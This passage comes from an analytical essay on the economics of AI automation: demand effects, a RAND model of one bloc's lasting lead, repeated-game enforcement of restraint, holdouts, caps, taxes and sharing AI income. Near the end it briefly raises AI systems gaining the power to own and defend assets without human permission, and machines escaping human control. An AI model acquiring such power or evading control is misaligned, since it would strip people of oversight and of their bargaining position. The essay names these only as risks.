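Falk and Tsoukalas consider whether owners could cancel the lost sales by spending part of their profits, including the money saved on wages, in the sector. They would have to spend a fraction ℓ/(w − c) of what they save, which is impossible whenever the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, because ℓ is then larger than the saving. In the example, owners would have to spend $80 out of every $40 saved.

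But this calculation leaves out the AI suppliers, who receive the $60 that the firm now pays for AI. If the owners and suppliers each spent 80 per cent of their new income in the sector, they would spend $32 and $48, replacing the workers' $80. Demand in the sector therefore falls only if owners and suppliers spend less of the money than workers did, or spend more of it elsewhere. They probably would spend much of it elsewhere, on chips and power stations for instance. A restaurant chain could then fail even if total demand held up, because producers who reinvest can buy the economy's output.

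Whether total demand holds up may depend on the central bank. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model a whole economy in which workers spend all their wages, while owners save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Nominal wages adjust slowly in the model, so weak demand can cause unemployment. In their numerical example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 per cent and would raise output by 10 per cent if everyone stayed employed.

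If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output falls instead. Owners' consumption and investment depend on the interest rate and their total income, and with a fixed rate that income returns to its original level. If capital's share rises from 40 to 43 per cent while its income stays at 40, output must fall from 100 to about 93. Investment does not offset the fall, because firms that expect weak sales have no reason to expand. Workers' income falls from 60 to about 53, which is 57 per cent of the lower output.

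If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, investment rises first and output eventually reaches 110. Workers consume less at first, but their 57 per cent share of the larger economy eventually comes to almost 63. In the long run they gain from the same automation that would otherwise have cut their income by an eighth, and no agreement to limit it is needed.

Fornaro and Wolf see two obstacles to this outcome, though they do not predict a slump. Early on, real wages must fall to keep everyone employed, and since money wages are sticky, that happens through inflation. Later, consumer demand may be so weak that full employment would require an interest rate below zero, which central banks have trouble delivering.

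The paper attributes the slump to a coordination failure, but not in the sense of the assurance game. Its firms automate because machines are cheaper, whatever other firms do, so trust among them would not prevent the slump. In this model, the remedy is economic policy, and firms could keep automating.

Evidence could help separate these accounts. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for profits that fall during mass layoffs, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They accept that displacement is not yet large enough for this pattern to show up. If it did appear, overly high interest rates could also be the cause, so economists would need to check whether demand had fallen because of automation or the central bank's failure to respond.

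### Countries that fear falling behind

A country that restrains alone may lose more than sales, and how much more depends on whether its rivals' lead would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), models two blocs of countries, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any work that people do. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if economic feedback keeps widening its lead, so that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

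The model tracks the gaps between the blocs in technology, in deployment (how widely they use AI), in hardware and in other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means parity. Once the leader's initial head start is over, and as long as hardware is plentiful, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z follow

dx/dt = λ_x·x + a·z

dz/dt = b·x + λ_z·z

The parameter a now measures how strongly wider use improves the technology, as developers learn from experience, and b measures how strongly better technology widens its use. λ_x and λ_z are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks by itself. They are negative if imitation and the spread of knowledge shrink the gap. At −0.14 per year, for instance, half the gap disappears in about five years.

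Both gaps close if

λ_x + λ_z < 0 and λ_x·λ_z > ab

These conditions fail if λ_x is positive, meaning that AI speeds up its own improvement enough for a lead in technology to grow on its own. But a lead can also grow when both λs are negative, because technology and deployment can reinforce each other even if neither lead would grow alone. For example, if each λ is −0.2, their product is 0.04, and the gaps widen whenever a and b are both above 0.2.

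Scarce hardware slows this down, because a bloc can't use more AI than its chips and power stations will run. It can also protect the leader, who has more income to spend on hardware. Let m be the strength of that link, which Sytsma interprets roughly as the share of national income that goes into extra AI infrastructure. With λ_h for the hardware gap's own tendency to fade, and a negative λ_x, the lead grows if

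a·m > λ_x(λ_h + m)

If λ_x and λ_h are both −0.15 and a is 0.2, the gaps close when m is 0.05 and widen when it is 0.07. Slow investment in other capital mostly delays the result.

These are parameter thresholds. Beyond them, parity between the blocs is unstable, so even the smallest lead grows.

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma draws them at random from wide ranges:

| Parameter | What it measures | Range |
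|---|---|---|
| λ_x | Technology gap's own growth or decay | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | Decay of the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | Decay of the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| a | Learning from use | 0 to 1 |
| b | Better technology leading to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| m | Income leading to more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

In 4,000 simulations, the gap between leader and follower closes in only 20 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62 per cent, the leader's income reaches a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. A head start of two years instead of three months makes such extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often the lead grows.

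The percentages reflect the chosen ranges more than they reflect the world. Within these ranges, any positive λ_x makes the lead grow, and five eighths of the range for λ_x is positive, so most of the divergence follows directly from Sytsma's choice of that range. Of the 2,024 simulations that reach a hundredfold gap, 96 per cent have a positive λ_x. In the other 82, the lead becomes extreme without self-improving AI, nearly always because the leader reinvests its income in hardware.

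The upper limit of 0.5 rests on three guesses. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after rivals have copied what they can. If only a twentieth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give about 0.1. The speed at which ideas spread between rivals is therefore one of the model's most important and least certain numbers.

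The model also has no explicit trade in goods or AI services, and no movement of engineers between countries. It assumes that technology spreads at a constant rate, but followers might copy more as they fall further behind, because there is more to copy. Sytsma notes that such catch-up would make divergence less common and turn an endlessly growing gap into a very large but finite one.

### What a lasting lead does to the game

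The blocs in this model never choose whether to automate, so the model cannot show which game countries are playing. It can still inform estimates of the payoff to a country that restrains alone. That country falls behind for some years and then recovers if gaps between countries close by themselves, but it may never catch up if they widen.

In the assurance game, restraining alone had a payoff of 0, and a country had to be two-thirds sure that the other would restrain too. If the lead would fade and the payoff were 1, being more than half sure would be enough. If the lead would last and the payoff were −7, the country would have to be more than 90 per cent sure. Both countries might then want joint restraint as much as before but still give it up, because wrongly trusting the other would do so much more harm.

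Waiting to see what the rival does is also risky. In the simulations that end in a hundredfold gap, Sytsma lets the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader is five times as rich. Restrictions of medium strength prevent the hundredfold gap in 68 per cent of cases where λ_x is negative, but in only 6 per cent where it is positive. A government that believed in self-improving AI would therefore have little confidence that it could hold back now and respond later.

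A lasting lead might also raise the payoff from automating alone. If governments valued dominance more than joint restraint, the assurance game would become a prisoner's dilemma, and each government would automate even if it trusted the others to hold back. Sytsma's model measures how far incomes would diverge, but not how much governments would value dominance. A country that mainly feared domination by others could still prefer joint restraint.

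## What would make restraint hold

If two actors face a prisoner's dilemma only once, both automate. But governments and large firms deal with each other for years, and if one breaks an agreement, its partners may stop holding back from then on. Game theorists call this a repeated game, and in it promises can be credible even if nobody would keep them in a single round.

Suppose two countries have agreed to hold back, and each gets 3 a year as long as both do. A country that cheats gets 5 until its partner finds out a year later. Both then automate for good, and the cheater gets P a year. A discount factor measures how much a country cares about the future. At 0.9, a payoff next year is worth 90 per cent of the same payoff now. Keeping the promise is the better choice if the discount factor is at least

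2/(5 − P)

The 2 is the gain from a year of cheating, and 5 − P is how far the cheater's payoff drops when its partner responds. If P is 1, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough.

Cheating is more tempting the longer it takes to discover. The last column of the table shows how long a country's partner could take to discover cheating before cheating became worthwhile, assuming the country has a discount factor of 0.95 a year.

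| Cheater's yearly payoff after discovery, P | Discount factor needed if discovery takes a year | Longest delay that still deters cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 13.5 years |
| 2 | 0.67 | 7.9 years |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 4.4 years |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | just under a year |
| 3 or more | none is enough | none |

When P reaches 3, the cheater does at least as well after discovery as it did before it cheated, so it will cheat however patient it is.

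### Why self-replicating capital weakens the threat

P depends on what happens to the machines that the cheater built before anyone noticed. In Solow's model, diminishing returns erode a lead in capital. With a capital share of one third and δ at 5 per cent, the lead halves about every 21 years once both countries are near the steady state. In the linear model, if sA exceeds δ, both countries' machines multiply at the same rate, so a country that cheated its way to twice as much capital still has twice as much a century later. It also isn't slowed down by having to find workers for the extra machines.

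Whether the lead fades matters as much as how big it is. Suppose that in the first year after discovery the lead adds 1.5 to the 1 that the cheater would get anyway. If the lead stays at 1.5 for ever, restraint holds only if the discount factor is at least 0.8. If the lead halves every year, 0.63 is enough. If it grows by 5 per cent a year, no discount factor is high enough, and very patient countries have the most reason to cheat, because they care most about the distant years when the lead is largest.

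Members could restore the threat with a punishment that does more than end the agreement, such as a deposit that each member forfeits if it cheats. With a discount factor of 0.9, a deposit worth 2.3 is enough when P is 3, but it has to be worth 7.3 when P is 3.5. The members also have to trust whoever holds the deposits to pay them back.

### Agreements that leave someone out

A holdout is a country or company that stays outside the agreement. Suppose one has 5 per cent of the world's capital, and its capital grows 20 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. In the share equation, the ratio of its capital to everyone else's starts at 1 to 19 and grows at 20 per cent a year, so it holds half of all capital after (ln 19)/0.2 years, or about 15 years.

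Recruiting more members delays the holdout only a little. If it started with 1 per cent instead of 5, it would need 23 years. Halving the gap in growth rates instead would make it 29 years. A partial agreement therefore only delays the outcome unless its members can slow the holdout down by limiting its inputs, markets or returns.

Limits on inputs can be very effective for a while. In the two-good economy where each machine needs 10 tonnes of materials, a holdout might have workshops but no mine. If members sell it only 1,000 tonnes a year, it can build 100 machines a year. If a tenth of its machines wear out each year, its stock levels off at 1,000 machines. The limit disappears once the holdout opens its own mine, so limits work best on inputs that are hard to reproduce, such as the lithography machines that only ASML makes.

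Restricting a holdout's access to markets has less effect when its capital can replicate itself. A holdout that sells AI services abroad loses income if coalition members stop buying. But in von Neumann's economy, producers are each other's customers, and a holdout whose machines can supply one another doesn't need foreign buyers. Members could also tax the holdout's income, but only what it earns inside the coalition. In Wossnig's simulation, such a tax greatly reduced how much of the host country's capital the foreign AI company acquired.

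Sytsma compares the chip and supply-chain restrictions described earlier, which limit a leader's inputs, with procurement rules and technical standards that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Both kinds of restriction begin once the leader is five times as rich as the follower. The table shows how often they stop a lead that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold within twenty years.

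| Restriction | Technology lead grows by itself | Lead depends on reinvestment and learning from use |
|---|---|---|
| Weak limits on inputs | 3% | 30% |
| Strong limits on inputs | 12% | 93% |
| Weak limits on markets | 0.3% | 10% |
| Strong limits on markets | 0.8% | 19% |

The right-hand column is based on only about eighty simulations. The low success rates in the middle column partly reflect how Sytsma defines a strong restriction, which is one that lowers λ_x, the rate at which the technology gap widens by itself, by 0.06. If λ_x starts at 0.3, the gap keeps widening. A policy that cut λ_x by more would work better, though it isn't obvious what that policy would be once the leader's AI is improving itself.

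Strong limits on inputs prevent about a quarter of the self-improving cases if they begin early, while the income gap is still small. A coalition that waits for clear proof that the holdout is pulling ahead gives up much of its leverage.

### Limits on machines and limits on abilities

An agreement could cap how much AI capacity anyone may deploy. In Caballero's model, the high-capital state disappears if the usable amount of AI is below a critical size. Even a temporary cap could have a permanent effect in that model if it lasted until the capital stock had shrunk below the middle state, because the economy would then keep moving towards the low state after the cap ended. In the linear model, a temporary cap only postpones growth. The low state in Caballero's model also disappears if AI improves by a few per cent, so the agreement's members might soon have to bring the cap back.

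An agreement could instead limit what AI systems can do. In Korinek and Suh's model, if machines can never do more than a fixed share of tasks, output has a ceiling however many machines there are. Such a limit would hold back growth without anyone having to count machines. But it has to come before machines can do all the work in their own supply chain. After that, self-replicating capital can multiply without becoming more intelligent, because growth in the linear model requires only that A be high enough, even if it never rises. A limit on the intelligence of new AI models would then not apply to the robots already building more robots.

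Many recent proposals act on income instead. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys proposed taxes on capital, chips, robots, energy and the output of AI models, along with plans to spread ownership. It also covers state-issued permits for computing power and robots, which could limit the number of machines, but only if states issued few enough permits. One country's permits also wouldn't bind a country that refused to join.

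A cap also depends on members being able to see each other's machines. In Ely and Szentes's model, full transparency makes an efficient economy possible, but small monitoring errors let machines that copy themselves slightly faster go undetected. An agreement between countries, though, may be able to tolerate small breaches. If a member with 5 per cent of all capital secretly grew its stock one percentage point a year faster than the rest, it would need almost 300 years to reach half of the total. Inspectors therefore mainly have to catch large breaches quickly.

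### When rising costs do the work of a cap

Accumulation might also limit itself. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the Social Contract*, adds running costs to a model in which AI capital can improve itself. With the symbols changed to avoid clashes, AI capital Λ follows

dΛ/dt = J + (μ − δ)Λ − F − V(Λ)

J is investment from outside, μ is the rate at which AI capital expands by improving itself, and F is fixed costs. V(Λ) covers costs that rise with scale, such as energy and coordination. If V eventually grows as a power of Λ greater than one, accumulation stops at a finite level. AI capital grows without limit if V rises less than in proportion to Λ, μ exceeds δ, and demand holds up.

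For example, suppose μ − δ is 0.1, J and F cancel out, and V is 0.001Λ². With 10 units of AI capital, the costs V take 1 per cent of the stock each year, so the stock grows by 9 per cent. With 100 units, they take 10 per cent and growth stops.

Stiefenhofer suggests that governments could create such costs deliberately, for instance by taxing scale. In the example, a tax that doubled V would halve the limit to 50 units. If AI then got better at improving itself and μ − δ rose to 0.2, the limit would return to 100, so a fixed schedule of charges would not keep the limit fixed. Owners could also split their machines among many companies to pay the lowest rate, unless the charge depended on the total across the economy.

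Fixed costs add a threshold in the stock of AI capital. If F exceeds J by 1.6, a stock below 20 units can't cover its costs and shrinks, while a larger one grows to 80. If F exceeds J by more than 2.5, no amount of AI capital can sustain itself. A small holdout that couldn't afford its own chip plants might therefore fail even without sanctions. The example also contradicts one of Stiefenhofer's theorems, under which AI capital reaches the same positive level from any starting point when costs rise this fast.

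Two of Stiefenhofer's other claims are too strong. In the example, constant costs of 12 per cent of the stock would also prevent unlimited growth, provided outside investment stayed fixed. This is a counterexample to the claim that people can keep an economic role without outside intervention only if costs rise faster than scale. For any ordinary σ above one, more AI capital raises wages, and only the labour share falls to zero. The paper concludes that unlimited AI capital drives wages to zero whenever capital and labour are substitutes, but its proof works only for a parameter value outside the normal range of the CES function.

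### Taxing what machines earn

In Edhan and Hellman's model, taxes on machine income make breakaway harder because they reduce the saving that pays for more machines. In the earlier illustration, owners save 30 per cent of their income, continued automation costs 17 per cent of output, and breakaway comes when AI capital earns a third of labour-type income. If a tax takes 20 per cent of the income from both kinds of capital and owners save 30 per cent of the rest, breakaway comes only when AI capital earns 55 per cent of labour-type income. A tax above 43 per cent prevents breakaway at any level of automation.

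This prevents breakaway but not necessarily automation, which workers' savings or foreign loans could still finance. But if the government put the revenue into a fund that bought machines, the restraint would disappear. If it gave the revenue to young people who saved much of it, accumulation could speed up, as in Jones and Manuelli's economies.

Governments also need to tax something that will still earn income later. Growiec and colleagues treat production as a combination of physical capital and instructions, which can come from people or from AI. Software is easy to copy, so once AI can do all the thinking, machines and computing hardware become the scarce input and eventually earn nearly all income. A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text in which companies measure AI output, could then raise a lot of money at first and almost nothing later, while a tax on hardware would still have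 income to tax.

That conclusion assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes. If a few companies control the best models and can keep charging for them, as the foreign owner does in Wossnig's simulation, a tax on AI services would keep raising money as long as their market power lasted.

### Bargaining over the proceeds

A tax lasts only if the people who pay it can't get rid of it. Stiefenhofer models this as a game in which the public and the owners of AI capital negotiate a tax on AI income every period. A rate that is too low gives the public little now, and one that is too high leads owners to invest less, which leaves less to share later.

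Stiefenhofer argues that this game has an equilibrium with a constant tax rate that neither side gains by abandoning. The proof requires the stock of AI capital to stay below a finite limit, so it applies if running costs or a cap stop accumulation, but not if machines keep multiplying forever. The theorem also allows any tax rate from 0 to 100 per cent, so it does not guarantee that people would receive anything.

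Political power is one of three things that can break the bargain. In Stiefenhofer's model, redistribution ends once the owners' share of bargaining power, k, passes a critical value. For example, if each side cares only about its income, and wages and AI income are both 50, the formula gives a tax rate of 1 − 2k. Owners with a quarter of the power pay 50 per cent, and owners with half or more pay nothing. The rate falls smoothly to zero as k rises, so k has a threshold, but crossing it does not cause a sudden collapse.

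If wages fall to 10 and AI income rises to 90, owners escape the tax only when k is 0.9 or more. Redistribution apparently becomes easier to sustain after people have lost most of their wages. This is because the bargaining formula assumes that both sides get zero if they fail to agree. Owners who could keep their whole income without a deal would have no reason to accept any tax. The result therefore depends on people being able to shut the machines down or seize the income they produce, through courts, police or control of the electricity supply. Automation could weaken that ability even if k never changed.

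Unexpectedly fast growth can also break a bargain. Both sides may accept a rate while AI capital is growing slowly, but Stiefenhofer expects owners to demand new terms once that capital has multiplied. This part of the proof mostly lists reasons someone might want to renegotiate, though it still supports agreeing in advance on how the rate should change.

Finally, AI systems might themselves become parties to the bargain. Under Stiefenhofer's condition, they must prefer the deal to anything they could get by leaving it. That is close to a definition of a stable deal, but it does show why it is dangerous for AI systems to be able to own and defend more without human permission, since this improves their alternatives to the deal.

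### Sharing in place of stopping

Wide ownership would change who benefits from the machines but would not necessarily slow accumulation. If everyone held an equal stake and reinvested as much as today's owners do, breakaway would come at the same point. Accumulation would slow only if the new owners spent more of their income.

Growiec and colleagues compare universal basic capital, which gives everyone a right to part of the income from capital, with a basic income paid for by taxing capital. The two can produce the same incomes after tax. But a stake in capital grows automatically with the economy, whereas governments have to keep raising a basic income. If output grew by 20 per cent a year, a basic income that started at 10 per cent of output and was never raised would be worth 1.6 per cent of output ten years later. Owners who pay the tax also have a reason to hide income, move capital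 abroad and lobby against increases. Stakes in capital would have to be unsellable, or ownership would become concentrated again.

Nayebi (2026), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, calculates how productive AI would have to be to fund a transfer of $12,000 a year to every American adult, about 11 per cent of output. In the model, machines can do 42 per cent of tasks, and operating costs take 60 per cent of what AI earns. AI must become about 5.6 times as productive at those tasks as today's automation if the public receives 14.5 per cent of the remainder, roughly the effective federal corporate income tax rate, or 3.2 times as productive if the public receives a third.

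These figures imply an impossible result. The revenue, as a share of output, is AI capital's share of income multiplied by the fraction left after costs and by the fraction that the public receives. If 40 per cent is left after costs and the public receives 14.5 per cent of that, AI capital would have to earn 190 per cent of output to raise 11 per cent of output. The formula behind the 5.6 allows this because it doesn't require the incomes of AI and workers to add up to the total. Even if the public received a third, AI capital would have to earn 83 per cent of all income.

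The check strengthens Nayebi's main conclusion that better AI won't pay for broad transfers unless the public can claim enough of the proceeds. Under these assumptions about costs and taxes, no AI would be good enough to fund them. If AI capital earned half of all income and costs took 60 per cent of that income, the public would need 55 per cent of the remainder to fund the transfers. If costs took only 20 per cent, it would need about 28 per cent.

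Public ownership can raise the share without higher tax rates. Nayebi points to Singapore, whose government may spend up to half of the expected long-run returns on its reserves, and to Norway's oil fund. When a few AI companies dominate the market, governments have larger profits to tax, but customers also become more dependent on those companies.

Sharing the income from machines has its own coordination problem, because countries may compete for data centres by offering low taxes. One proposal in Growiec and colleagues' survey bases companies' contributions on their sales in each country, so that moving the headquarters abroad wouldn't reduce what a company owes. Coordinating on sharing is still easier than agreeing to stop, because a country that shares the income can keep building machines and doesn't fall behind, as a country that restrains itself alone does. But sharing leaves people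 exposed to the other dangers of automation, such as machines that escape human control.

### What restraint costs

The largest cost of restraint may be lost output. In Binder's illustration with realistic saving, a fully automated economy doubles every 2.2 years. After ten years it would be about 23 times its original size, while an economy held to 2 per cent annual growth would be 22 per cent larger. If members then lifted the restraint, they would get the same growth about ten years late, so the loss would be permanent only for people who died in the meantime.

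Workers as well as owners could lose from restraint. In Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. An agreement that held the pace to 1 per cent would cut wage growth from 18 to 2 per cent a year. In Caballero's example, staying in the low state means giving up a wage gain of about 3.5 per cent. Where wages behave like this, the case for restraint has to rest on something other than pay, such as political influence or safety.

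Evasion shifts the burden onto whoever complies. Growiec and colleagues expect tax havens and creative transfers within multinational companies if countries tax capital without cooperating. Physical limits may be easier to enforce than taxes on profits, since a company can move a patent to another country far more easily than a power station.

Enforcement can also go wrong when nobody has cheated. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that one country wrongly concludes its partner has broken the agreement. With P at 2.5, the discount factor needed to sustain restraint rises only from 0.8 to 0.84. But if punishment is permanent, the agreement lasts only twenty years on average. A more forgiving rule would let the agreement survive mistakes, but it would also reduce the penalty for cheating.

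The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the enforcer itself could cheat. A body that could stop every country from building machines would need inspectors everywhere and the power to cut off chips or electricity. If it kept some AI capacity for itself, or exempted its allies, it could become the holdout with 5 per cent of capital, and nobody could limit its inputs. Members could divide the work, so that one body counts machines, another holds the deposits and the members vote on sanctions. That would make abuse harder but slow the response, and when a cheater's lead lasts, a delay of a few years can be enough to make cheating worthwhile.
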